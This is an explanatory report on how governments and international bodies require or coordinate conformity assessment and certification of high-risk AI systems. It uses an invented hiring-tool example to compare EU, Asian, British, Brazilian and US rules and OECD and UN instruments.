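# International Coordination of Mandatory Certification for High-Risk AI Systems

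## What is mandatory certification of an AI system, and why would countries coordinate it?

Mandatory certification of an AI system means that nobody may legally sell or use the system until an independent organisation has checked it against set requirements and confirmed in writing that it meets them. Governments have long had such rules for medical devices and cars. Some now extend them, or a lighter version in which the maker does the checking, to AI systems whose mistakes could injure people or deprive them of a job or a loan. Each government writes its own rules, so a firm that sells software in several countries may have to prove much the same thing several times. International coordination means making these checks consistent from country to country, or getting countries to accept each other's results. Candidates to host that work include the United Nations, to which nearly every country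 belongs, and the OECD, a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries that draws up shared policy standards.

An invented case will help. A firm with ten employees makes software that reads job applications and ranks the candidates. It wants to sell this hiring tool in five countries, each with its own law on AI in recruitment. (The European Union would count as one country here, because its members share a single AI law.)

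### The steps of an assessment

The vocabulary comes from the ISO/IEC 17000 series, published by ISO and IEC, two Geneva bodies that write international technical standards. The general term is conformity assessment, which means any procedure that shows whether a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. The requirements may be detailed or general. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a technical report from the European standards organisations, repeats the ISO/IEC definition and notes that a procedure counts as conformity assessment even if it finds that the requirements are not met.

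ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) divides the work into selection and determination, then review, decision and attestation, and finally surveillance. For the hiring tool, selection means deciding which version to examine, for which kinds of job, against which requirements and with what sample of applications. In determination, the assessor gathers evidence by running the sample through the tool, reading the technical file and questioning the engineers. A reviewer, usually someone other than the assessor, then checks whether the evidence is sufficient and covers every requirement. A decision follows, and then the attestation, a written statement that the tool conforms. Surveillance later repeats parts of this process, because the firm will update its software and the applicants will change.

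Determination can take several forms. Testing measures a property by a fixed procedure. For example, an assessor might feed the tool thousands of applications and record how often it ranks equally qualified men and women differently. Inspection relies more on professional judgement, as when an examiner reviews the training data and documentation. Both can contribute to product certification, which ends in a certificate for the tool itself. In management-system certification, an auditor checks whether the firm has working procedures for tasks such as trying out new versions or handling complaints, so a firm can be certified and still make a bad product.

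That difference matters more for AI than for toasters. Kuch and Kirmes, in *AI Certification*, argue that the existing ISO/IEC procedures can handle AI systems without a new layer of standards. Both work for Germany's national accreditation body, which has a stake in that conclusion. But they concede that when a system is a neural network whose behaviour nobody can reliably predict, assessors have to evaluate it indirectly, through the firm's management system and monitoring in use. They call management-system certificates "the only trust anchor available" for such systems. A buyer of the hiring tool would then have good evidence about the company but less about the tool itself.

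Developers can test their own products with whatever method suits those products, but assessors need methods that give comparable results across different products and laboratories. Without that comparability, a regulator in one country has little reason to rely on a test result from another.

### Who does the assessing, and what makes it compulsory

Certification is conformity assessment by an independent third party that ends in a written attestation. If the provider of a system carries out the assessment and signs the declaration, that is self-assessment. ANSI's *conformity assessment approaches*, a guide from the American standards institute, makes the same distinction, in that a supplier may test and inspect its own product and declare that it conforms, but cannot certify it.

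Certifiers also have to be checked. Accreditation formally confirms that a conformity assessment body (an organisation that tests, inspects or certifies) is competent, and the accreditor also examines its impartiality. For the hiring tool, the accreditor would examine the certifier, and the certifier would examine the firm and its product. According to Kuch and Kirmes, this chain of checks lets a foreign authority treat a certifier's results as equal to those of its own national bodies.

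Self-assessment is quicker and cheaper than third-party assessment, and the provider knows its system better than an outside assessor does. But the provider also has an incentive to pass its own system. ANSI suggests third-party testing where the risks of non-compliance are high, or where someone needs a factual basis for the verdict. In the impact assessment published with its 2021 draft of the EU AI Act, the European Commission wrote that independent assessors would protect fundamental rights more effectively than internal checks. It still proposed internal checks for most high-risk uses, including recruitment.

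Neither self-assessment nor certification is inherently mandatory. ISO and IEC standards are voluntary, and many firms buy certificates simply to reassure customers. A law makes assessment mandatory by banning the sale or use of a system without the required declaration or certificate. The EU AI Act requires providers of hiring tools to assess their own systems, which is mandatory self-assessment rather than certification. According to *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using automated hiring tools unless an independent audit has examined them for bias within the past year. Unlike the EU AI Act, this law requires an independent assessor for hiring tools, but the audit covers only bias.

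### High-risk uses and frontier models

"High-risk" here describes what people use a system for. The Commission's 2021 criteria included how severe the harm could be, how many people it might affect, whether it could be reversed, and whether those affected could opt out or were in a weak position relative to the system's user. Job applicants are vulnerable by most of these criteria. The Commission declined to label whole sectors as high-risk, reasoning that a court's document-management system may be harmless, while a system in a seemingly low-risk sector may be harmful.

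Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their day, such as those behind the leading chatbots. Rules for them depend little on the customer's purpose and mainly on what the model can do, such as help someone carry out a cyberattack, or on the computing power used to train it, which is a rough proxy for capability. One product can involve both categories. If the hiring tool runs on a frontier model, the model's developer may be responsible for the model's capabilities, while the ten-person firm is responsible for the ranking of applicants. Certifying the model would not show whether the ranking is fair.

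### One tool, five assessments

Estimates of what five assessments would cost usually start from the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment, which calculated the cost of a provider's duties by multiplying estimated hours by average wages. It estimated a maximum of €2,763 for duties concerning data, €4,390 for documentation and traceability, and €3,627 for information to users. The Commission put the total at roughly €10,000 and subtracted about a third for work that a competent firm would do anyway, leaving €6,000 to €7,000 per system. Having an independent body review the documentation would add €3,000 to €7,500. The Commission assumed that an average AI system costs €170,000 to develop.

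Everything beyond those figures is illustrative. The table below assumes that all five countries require an independent review, which the Commission did not propose for hiring tools. It also assumes that meeting each country's requirements costs as much as meeting the Commission's, and that no work done for one country can be reused for another.

| Arrangement | Meeting the requirements | Independent review | Total | Share of development cost |
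|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five sets of requirements, five reviews | €30,000–35,000 | €15,000–37,500 | €45,000–72,500 | 26–43% |
| One shared set, five reviews | €6,000–7,000 | €15,000–37,500 | €21,000–44,500 | 12–26% |
| One shared set, one review that all accept | €6,000–7,000 | €3,000–7,500 | €9,000–14,500 | 5–9% |

Countries can coordinate by agreeing on requirements, which saves this firm €24,000 to €28,000, and by accepting one another's reviews, which saves a further €12,000 to €30,000. The middle row shows the case where countries do only the first, and the firm would still pay five assessors to confirm the same facts.

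The top row overstates the burden, because a company can reuse part of one country's technical file in another. The sums are still large for a small company. By the Commission's figures, a small or medium-sized European firm adds €174,000 of value in an average year, so the most expensive arrangement would cost between a quarter and two-fifths of that.

The underlying numbers are not very solid, and critics have objected most to what the Commission left out. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports the objection of Ben Mueller, an analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, whose much higher estimate included hundreds of thousands of euros for setting up a quality-management system. Commission staff replied that most companies making AI already have such a system and that counting it would be misleading. Haataja and Bryson (2021), in *What costs should we expect from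 the EU’s AI Act?*, found that the Commission had indeed excluded some categories of cost that appear in its own supporting study, and that the Center's report had conflated the two documents. Mueller's objection has force for a ten-person start-up, which may well have no such system. But unless the five countries each required a different system, the firm would build only one, so this large cost would be about the same in every row of the table and coordination would do little to reduce it.

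The European Commission has since become more cautious. In a 2025 working document on amending the Act, it wrote that no reliable calculations of compliance costs existed because most of the rules had yet to apply. It also warned that costs would rise significantly without harmonised standards, the European technical standards that give those who follow them a legal presumption of compliance. A fifth of respondents to its survey expected costs to rise by at least 80% without these standards, though only 44 companies answered.

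The review fee could also be higher, as prices for other products suggest. The 2021 assessment cites about €25,000 for the conformity assessment of a laptop and an average of €40,000 for a Dutch security assessment of digital products. At the Dutch price, five reviews of the hiring tool would cost €200,000, more than the tool cost to build.

Delay is harder to estimate. The Commission expected the review of one system's documents to take one to two and a half days, so five reviews would need at most twelve and a half days of an assessor's time. Waiting for decisions is likely to matter more. For illustration, if each country took three months from application to decision, a firm that could handle only one application at a time would need fifteen months to reach all five markets. With a single accepted assessment, it would need three months. A larger competitor with a legal department could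 file all five applications at once and also finish in three months.

A firm can only queue for an assessor if one exists. In Euronews (2025), Hanane Taidi, the head of TIC Council, a trade association of assessment companies, pointed out that many EU member states had missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities, and that no assessor in those states could be authorised under the Act until they did so. EPRS (2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, lists the same delays among the bottlenecks identified in the Commission's consultations. Within the EU, a firm can use an assessor in another member state, at some extra cost, because all members accept the result. Where countries do not accept each other's certificates, a firm cannot sell its system in a country that has no authorised assessor.

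### The case for coordinating, and the case against

The clearest reason to coordinate is to avoid duplicate costs, including the cost of finding out which rules apply. Faveri and colleagues describe firms that are unsure which frameworks and standards to follow and whom to hire to check them. The European Commission argued similarly that if it did nothing, member states would probably legislate one by one, and firms could face equal or higher costs from rules that might contradict each other. Its *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) therefore lists preventing a fragmented market among the law's objectives.

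Weak jurisdictions are another, less straightforward reason to coordinate. Faveri and colleagues worry about venue shopping, in which an international firm chooses the country with the most convenient rules. The Commission doubted that its own law would drive developers abroad, because the requirements apply to foreign firms that sell in Europe but not to European firms that sell only elsewhere. That reasoning holds while each country does its own checks. Once five countries accept each other's certificates, the maker of the hiring tool can go to the most lenient assessor among them, and the other four countries will accept the result. Mutual acceptance without common supervision of assessors therefore makes venue shopping worse, so mutual recognition agreements, the treaties by which countries accept the results of each other's assessors, need something like accreditation for those assessors.

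Another reason to coordinate is the shortage of people who can do the work. Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), the product of an international working group, found too few experts who understand both AI and certification, and predicted that demand would stretch them further. EU governments have told the Commission that they compete with private employers for the same staff. In 2021 the Commission estimated that supervision would take between one and 25 full-time employees per member state, plus about ten at EU level. It expected pooling to save more expertise than it required. A small country that cannot assemble a competent team might do better to rely on a neighbour's assessments than to run weak ones itself.

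One serious objection to coordination is that a shared standard spreads its mistakes to every country that adopts it. Suppose the five countries agree on a bias test that compares men with women, and older applicants with younger ones, but doesn't measure results for older women as a group. A hiring tool could pass both comparisons and still reject older women at a much higher rate. All five countries would then certify the same defect, whereas if each had its own test, there is a fair chance that one would find the fault and the others could learn from it. Employers who hold the certificate would also have less reason to look for the fault, and correcting the test would have to wait until all five governments agreed.

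The risk is real at present because neither the technical measures nor the goals for AI are settled. Kuch and Kirmes note that assessors lack objective, scientifically proven measures of bias in data or of a model's robustness, as well as agreed thresholds. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's group adds that governments, rather than standards committees, must first decide what society wants from AI. Five countries with different discrimination laws may decide differently, for defensible reasons.

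But separate regimes protect against a common error only if they differ. Faveri and colleagues observe that rule-makers often have to choose between writing a distinct rule and copying all or part of an existing one. If all five countries copy the same flawed test into national law, they share the mistake even without a treaty, and they also lose the savings of a joint system. A joint system would collect complaints from all five markets in one place, so regulators might notice the problem affecting the older women sooner.

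The ISO/IEC steps also allow an intermediate arrangement, in which countries accept the same evidence, the product of determination, but each conducts its own review and makes its own decision. The firm would pay for one round of testing, and a country with stricter discrimination law could set a stricter pass mark. Separate decisions would guard against a wrong threshold, but not against a test that left out older women.

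## Which governments require AI systems to be assessed, and how do their rules differ?

Few governments require certification of AI itself. The European Union and Vietnam have general AI laws that require high-risk systems to be checked before use, and a smaller group of them to be checked by an outside assessor. South Korea asks companies to try to obtain certification, and China requires providers of chatbots and similar services to submit a security assessment to the state. Japan's AI law requires no assessment. Britain and the United States rely mostly on older laws for particular products, though three bills on the most powerful models are pending in the US Congress.

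### How a system becomes high-risk in the EU

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires conformity assessment only for high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to (Annex I) or because of how it is used (Annex III).

Annex I of the AI Act lists EU product-safety laws. According to *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026), an AI system is high-risk under this annex if it meets two conditions. It must be a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the law must require a third-party assessment of the product. Software that looks for tumours in X-rays meets both conditions, because it is a medical device and EU law requires an outside assessor to check diagnostic software of that kind.

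The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law numbered 2026/1744, narrowed this route in July 2026. It excludes AI that only assists users, improves performance or automates a task, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. It also excludes products that need an outside assessor only for an unrelated reason, such as radio interference. Machinery moves from Section A of Annex I, where the Act's requirements apply directly, to Section B, where they apply only through each product's own sector law. Cars and aircraft were already in Section B. The Commission must write matching AI requirements into the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

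Annex III lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, gives exam scoring, CV sorting and credit scoring as examples, so the hiring tool from the previous section is covered. A listed system can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task. Software that only converts CVs to a common format might qualify, but software that ranks applicants would not. The provider decides whether the exemption applies, but it must document its reasons, which national authorities can ask to see, and register the system in an EU database.

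### Who carries out the assessment

Providers can sell AI systems for most of the high-risk uses in Annex III in Europe without first getting an outside certificate. The European Commission's *Article 43*, the official page for the Act's rule on assessment procedures, shows that in seven of the eight areas the provider must follow a procedure called internal control. This procedure does not involve a notified body, which is an assessor that a member state has authorised to do assessments required by EU law. The makers of credit-scoring software, exam-scoring software and the hiring tool will therefore assess their own systems.

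Under internal control, the provider first confirms that its quality-management system meets the Act's rules. It then uses its technical documentation to judge whether the AI system satisfies the requirements, which cover risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy and security. Finally, it confirms that the design process and the plan for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation. Nobody outside the company has to approve the result before launch, although regulators can demand the documentation later.

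Biometrics, the exception among the eight areas, covers systems that identify people at a distance, sort them into categories by their physical features or infer their emotions. Providers can choose between internal control and a notified body only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications, which are substitute rules that the Commission can write. Otherwise they must go to a notified body, which examines the quality-management system and the technical documentation. Providers would have to do so today because the standards are late. The European standards bodies had published only one of them by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's online timeline, *AI Act* (2025). A public regulator replaces the notified body if police, immigration or asylum authorities are to use the system.

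The same division appears in the codes that member states will use to tell the Commission what each notified body may assess. The European Parliament and Council created three codes for biometric uses and none for the other seven areas. The Commission can extend outside assessment to those areas without a new law, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies to do the work.

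Providers of AI in regulated products follow the assessment procedure in the product's own law. For the X-ray software, the notified body that examines the medical device also checks whether it meets the AI Act's requirements. The 2026 amendments add an assessment of the provider's quality-management system under the AI Act.

Even here, some product laws let a manufacturer skip third-party assessment if it follows harmonised standards. The European Parliament and Council confirmed that adding high-risk AI to the product does not remove this option, provided that standards or common specifications also cover all the AI requirements. A product can therefore be classed as high-risk because the law requires a third-party assessment, even though its manufacturer can avoid that assessment by following standards.

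The Commission's AI Office is responsible for any third-party assessment the Act requires when one company makes both a general-purpose model and the system that runs on it, or when the system is part of a very large online platform. The Commission must delegate the work to notified bodies, which the provider pays. AI in regulated products and several public-sector uses are exempt if a shared developer is the only reason the rule would apply, so the rule will matter mainly for biometric systems. The assessment covers the system and its use, and the Act has no certificate for the underlying model.

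### What the CE marking allows

After a successful assessment, the provider signs a declaration of conformity, which it must keep for ten years, and puts the CE marking on the system, in digital form if the system is software. Most Annex III systems also need an entry in the EU database. The provider may then sell in all 27 member states, and none can require a second assessment against the same requirements. The cheapest arrangement in the previous section's table will therefore be the normal one inside the EU.

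The provider of an AI system applies the CE marking itself, though people often take it for a public body's seal of approval. The marking looks the same whether only the provider has assessed the system or a notified body has examined it, except that in the second case the notified body's identification number appears beside the letters. Regulators can order a CE-marked system off the market if it turns out not to comply.

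A system must be assessed again if it is substantially modified. For systems that keep learning after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. A hiring tool that retrains every month within those documented limits could keep its original declaration of conformity, but adding a feature that scores video interviews would probably require another assessment.

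A provider that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts, and the 2026 amendments extend this concession to somewhat larger firms. If the ten-person maker of the hiring tool had a turnover of €1 million, its maximum fine would be €30,000.

### When the duties begin

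None of these assessments is compulsory yet. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for Annex III systems and 2 August 2027 for AI in Annex I products. The European Parliament and Council moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 because the standards were late and member states were slow to name national authorities.

The amending regulation is dated 8 July 2026 and records the European Parliament's vote on 16 June and the Council's decision on 29 June, although Parliament's own timeline gives 29 May as the adoption date. The regulation was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a guide by the law firm A&O Shearman.

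If a provider has lawfully sold even one unit of a type and model before the relevant date, it can keep selling identical units without assessment until it significantly changes the design. This helps a manufacturer of equipment with a fixed design more than a software company, which may revise its product every few weeks. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

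Under a transitional rule, notified bodies that already work under product laws may also assess AI if they have shown that they meet certain of the AI Act's conditions. They must apply for designation under the Act within 18 months of the amendments' entry into force, by late January 2028. The operative article sets a deadline only for this application, but the preamble describes the interim power itself as lasting 18 months. The article's version is more workable, because under the preamble's version, the power would expire six months before assessments of AI in products become compulsory, and any body still waiting for designation would have to stop assessing AI.

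### The critique of borrowed procedures

The EU built the AI Act on its existing product laws so that manufacturers would not need two assessments for one product. Jacobs and colleagues at Germany's accreditation body argue that the resulting risk classification does not properly account for risks specific to AI.

Under the second condition of the Annex I route, AI in a product counts as high-risk only if the product's own law requires a third-party assessment, but legislators wrote those laws mostly with hazards such as crushing, burning or electric shock in mind. Suppose two manufacturers build the same image-recognition component into different products, and it fails equally often in both. If only one product needs an outside assessor because of those older hazards, only that one contains high-risk AI. The difference may reflect the real danger, since a fault in a lift can do more harm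 than a fault in a toy, but nobody has to check whether it does.

Most of these product laws draw their assessment procedures from a common EU menu of eight modules, labelled A to H, which involve outside assessors to varying degrees. Jacobs and colleagues question whether several of these modules suit AI. One possible reason is that examining one pressure valve reveals a lot about the next thousand, whereas an AI model's errors may appear only with data that was not part of the examination. The choice of module also determines what kind of body may do the assessment and which conditions it must meet, so weaknesses in the product laws also affect who assesses AI systems and what is required of them.

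The critique predates the final amendments, which answer part of it. Assessment of the provider's quality-management system now also applies to AI in products, which is useful where testing a product cannot show whether it complies. But lawmakers kept the classification rule and reaffirmed the manufacturer's choice of procedure. They also added machinery to Section B, for which Jacobs and colleagues found no assessment against the AI Act's requirements. The size of that gap for machinery depends on what the Commission writes into the machinery law by 2028.

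The authors' employer again has a stake in the conclusion, but their point about classification follows from the wording of the Act, which readers can check.

### Laws in Asia, Britain and Brazil

Vietnam's AI law, which took effect on 1 March 2026, comes closest to the European model. Providers classify their own systems as high, medium or low risk, and high-risk systems need a conformity assessment before use and again after significant changes. High-risk systems on a list drawn up by the Prime Minister must be certified by a registered or recognised assessment body. Providers of other high-risk systems can do the assessment themselves or hire such a body. Systems already in operation when the law took effect have until March 2027 to comply, or September 2027 in health, education and finance. The law leaves the size of fines to government decrees.

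The Vietnamese government can make certification compulsory for hiring tools by adding them to a list. The European Commission could do much the same by using its power to extend outside assessment. Neither step would require a new law, and an exporter that reads only the statute could miss the change.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which has applied since 22 January 2026, covers "high-impact" AI in fields that include health care, energy, transport, recruitment and lending. Companies must decide in advance whether their system qualifies, and can ask the science ministry to confirm the answer. If it does, they must manage risks, explain results as far as is technically possible and keep a human in charge. They only have to try to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights and to obtain certification beforehand. State bodies are to give preference to products that have been through these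 steps, which gives companies that sell to the government a commercial reason to comply. Fines reach 30 million won (roughly €20,000) for offences such as disobeying a correction order, and the government has promised a grace period of at least a year.

China has no general AI law like the EU's. It requires assessments under 2023 rules on generative AI, which apply to public services that could shape opinion or mobilise people. The provider carries out a security assessment or hires someone to do it, then submits the results to the internet regulator, which decides whether to register the service. A technical document issued by the national cybersecurity standards committee in 2024 indicates what the assessment involved. Assessors put at least 1,000 test questions to the model, and at least 90% of its answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions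 that it should not answer. The risks assessed included discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and content that violates "core socialist values". Regulators can order a service to suspend operations, and they can impose fines under other laws, such as those on cybersecurity and personal data.

Japan's 2025 AI law calls on businesses to cooperate with government policy and lets ministries investigate harmful cases and give advice. It does not require systems to be assessed before sale, and it imposes no fines.

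In a 2023 white paper, the British government chose to leave AI to existing regulators, but some products must be assessed. Medical software above the lowest risk class needs a certificate from an approved body, and the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes the transport secretary responsible for authorising self-driving vehicles. A hiring tool needs no assessment before sale, although an employer that uses a biased one can be liable under equality law.

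Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill in December 2024, but at the start of 2026 it was still before the lower house. The bill would require the developer or user of a high-risk system to assess the system's impact on people's rights, but not to involve an outside certifier. Violations could bring fines of up to 2% of turnover in Brazil, capped at 50 million reais.

The rules differ less for medical devices. All six of these countries, like the EU and the United States, require official or third-party approval for riskier medical devices, including those that contain AI. A company that sells X-ray software already needs outside assessment nearly everywhere, under laws that mostly predate the current interest in AI.

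### The United States

US federal law has no general assessment requirement for high-risk uses of AI, and the debate in Washington is mainly about frontier models. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which directs agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and related tasks. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

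The order explicitly does not authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Participation under the order is voluntary, and developers that take part receive no certificate.

The administration has since asked for more, but still does not legally require it. In September, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. On 3 December, the administration and the companies set deadlines under the accord, including one at the end of the month for hiring external safety auditors. *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026), which quotes the news site Semafor, calls the accord nonbinding. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the companies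 as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, and reports January deadlines for control standards and board reviews.

The US Congress is considering stronger measures. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals, none of which is law. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

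- The FRONTIER Act relies on independent verification organisations and sets no binding federal safety standards. An earlier version had sponsors from both parties and would have required independent audits and transparency reports, as Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reported.
- The MONITOR Act also uses independent organisations, but a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. This is a licensing system.
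- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any deployment, including internal use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

Hashim and colleagues write that MONITOR would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. This may be a fair description of how companies behave, since they might hesitate to release a model over the government's objections, but it overstates the law, given the wording of the June order and the nonbinding accord. The distinction matters for international recognition because a foreign regulator cannot recognise an approval that has no legal form.

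The SAFE AI Act would be the slowest of the three bills to take full effect. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start 18 months after enactment. If the bill became law in January 2027, they would start in July 2028, about when the EU's rules for AI in products begin to apply. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so a developer with federal approval might still face further requirements in a state such as California.

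### Which differences would block a foreign certificate

| Jurisdiction | Scope | Assessor | Timing | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Annex III except biometrics | Uses such as hiring, credit and exams | Provider | Before sale, from December 2027 | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU, biometrics | Remote identification, categorisation, emotion recognition | Notified body, or provider if it fully applies standards | Before sale, from December 2027 | Same |
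| EU, Annex I products | AI in products such as medical devices and lifts | Usually a notified body | Before sale, from August 2028 | Same |
| Vietnam | High-risk systems | Recognised body for listed systems, otherwise provider or hired body | Before use, since March 2026 | Left to decrees |
| South Korea | High-impact AI | Company; outside certification encouraged | Before launch, since January 2026 | 30 million won |
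| China | Public generative AI services that can influence opinion | Provider or hired assessor, then state regulator | Before launch, since 2023 | Suspension; fines under other laws |
| Japan | No assessment under the AI law | None | None | None |
| UK | Particular products, such as medical devices | Approved body or government | Before sale or use | Depends on the sector's law |
| Brazil (bill) | High-risk systems | Developer or user | Not yet law | 2% of turnover, up to 50 million reais |
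| US, current order | Frontier models with advanced cyber capabilities | Federal agencies, voluntarily | Up to 30 days before release to partners | None |
| US, three bills | Frontier models | Government or independent organisations | Not yet law | Power to block release |

Differences in penalties would not prevent mutual acceptance, because countries can punish violations differently and still accept the same evidence that a product complies. Different starting dates cause only a temporary problem.

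A much greater obstacle is that many of these laws produce no certificate. For a hiring tool, the EU will have only the company's own declaration, so a Vietnamese official who wanted an independent opinion would not find one there. A Vietnamese certificate for the tool would not exempt the company from internal control in Europe, though the company could reuse much of the evidence.

The assessments also cover different things. An EU assessment covers a system used for a stated purpose, the Chinese one mainly covers the content a service produces for the public, and the American bills cover a model's dangerous capabilities. A European regulator reviewing a hiring tool would learn almost nothing about it from an American finding that the underlying model gives little help to hackers.

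Some requirements also reflect political choices that other governments reject, and better test methods would not remove this disagreement. No European regulator could accept a test of loyalty to socialist values as evidence of compliance with the AI Act, and China would be very unlikely to register a chatbot just because a European assessor had found it accurate and well documented.

Some laws also reserve the decision for a public authority. China's regulator decides on registration, the commerce secretary could block a model under the SAFE AI Act, and a European regulator acts as the notified body for police biometrics. Governments might accept foreign test results in such cases, but they are unlikely to let another country decide.

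The best candidates for acceptance are therefore products for which both sides already require an outside assessor and ask similar questions. Medical devices qualify, and facial recognition for private customers might too if Vietnam puts it on its certification list. Even then, a Vietnamese body could issue certificates valid in Europe only under an agreement between the EU and Vietnam.

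## What have the OECD and the UN agreed on AI so far, and does any of it bind?

Almost everything the OECD and the UN have agreed on AI is soft law, meaning commitments such as principles and recommendations that are not legally binding. None of it obliges a government to have AI systems tested or certified, or to accept another country's certificate. The main binding text is a treaty from the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU. The treaty requires governments to manage the risks of AI systems but not to certify them, and it was not yet in force in mid-June 2026.

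| Instrument | Who adopted it | Does it bind? | Testing and assessment | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles (2019, revised 2024) | OECD members, some other countries and the EU | No | Safe, traceable systems; continuous risk management | OECD reviews of government policy |
| Hiroshima Process code of conduct (2023) | G7 governments | No | Developers should test advanced systems, partly through outsiders | Companies publish answers to an OECD questionnaire |
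| UNESCO Recommendation (2021) | UNESCO's 193 members | Only duties to consider it and report | Impact assessments; certification as an option | Reports from governments |
| General Assembly resolutions 78/265 and 78/311 (2024) | UN members, by consensus | No | Risk management and impact assessment | No reports on compliance |
| Global Digital Compact (2024) | UN members | No | Compatible technical standards | Review in September 2027 |
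| Resolution 79/325 (2025) | UN members, by consensus | Only as the basis for two UN bodies | No duties for products | Yearly scientific report and meeting |
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | 21 signatories by June 2026 | Yes, for those that ratify, once in force | Risk management; testing "where appropriate" | Reports to the other parties |

### The OECD's principles and its definition of AI

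OECD governments adopted ten principles on AI in May 2019, and later that year the G20, which includes China, endorsed principles drawn from them. Five describe trustworthy AI, which should benefit people and the planet, respect human rights and fairness, and be transparent, robust and safe. The people who build or run it should be accountable for it. The other five are advice to governments on matters such as research funding, skills and international cooperation. The principles are an OECD Recommendation, which creates a political expectation but no legal duty. The OECD can adopt Decisions that bind its members, but it has not done so for AI.

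The accountability principle comes closest to conformity assessment. Under it, developers and users should keep track of data, processes and decisions, so that someone can later work out why a system produced a given result, and should manage risks throughout the system's life. In 2024 governments added that people should be able to override, repair or safely retire a system that threatens to cause undue harm. The principles don't specify who should check compliance or what should happen to a system that falls short.

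The OECD follows up on its AI principles by studying how governments implement them. Digital Watch's *OECD issues report on state of implementation of AI principles* describes the first such review, which found countries at different stages. Some were giving oversight of AI to an existing ministry, while others were creating a new body. Such a review can show that a country has an AI regulator, but not whether a hiring tool on sale there treats applicants fairly.

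Lawmakers have copied the OECD's definition of an AI system more than any other part of its work. The OECD Council updated the definition in November 2023, and slides by Perset (2024), then head of the OECD's AI policy observatory, give the text. An AI system runs on a machine and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", whether its goals are stated or only implied. Those outputs may be forecasts, advice, decisions or content, and they can affect the physical world or a virtual one. The hiring tool from the first section easily fits this definition, since it takes in applications and produces a ranking that influences who gets an interview.

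The EU AI Act, South Korea's AI Basic Act and the Council of Europe's treaty all use wording close to this definition. This helps in practice because two countries would struggle to accept each other's assessments if a product counted as AI in one and ordinary software in the other. But a common definition leaves doubtful cases. The preamble to the EU AI Act excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, such as a program that discards every application from a driver without a licence. A country that copied the definition without the preamble would have to decide for itself whether that program was AI.

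The principles have influenced national laws less uniformly. Yoichi Iida, an adviser to the Japanese government, told a UN meeting in July 2026 that Japan had based its guidelines and its AI law on them, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*. The EU supports the same principles, but its law requires an assessment before sale for every high-risk system, while Japan's requires none. Both laws are reasonable ways to apply the principles, which do not settle whether a government should require certification.

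### What companies report under the Hiroshima Process

In 2023, under Japan's chairmanship, the G7 group of seven large, wealthy democracies agreed on a code of conduct for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems. The code, part of the Hiroshima Process, lists eleven recommended actions. These include testing systems before and after release, including by independent outside testers, publishing the systems' capabilities and limits, sharing information about incidents, and supporting international technical standards.

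The OECD runs the follow-up, a reporting framework it opened in February 2025 and updated in May 2026. Companies that choose to take part answer a questionnaire about how they evaluate risks, protect their systems, govern themselves and label AI-generated content, and the OECD publishes the answers.

These reports resemble self-assessment, but they lack the commitment to listed requirements that would make them useful to a market regulator. A provider makes that commitment in its declaration under the EU AI Act, whereas a Hiroshima report only describes what a company does, with no pass mark or outside audit. A developer can truthfully report that it hires independent testers even if those testers found serious faults. A false answer might still bring a penalty in countries that prohibit misleading commercial statements, but under those laws rather than the framework.

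The framework is also of little use for most high-risk uses because it covers developers of advanced models, not firms like the maker of the hiring tool. OECD Secretary-General Mathias Cormann has spoken of making the code and the OECD's guidance on responsible business easier for smaller companies to use, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote by Mathias Cormann OECD Secretary-General India AI Impact*.

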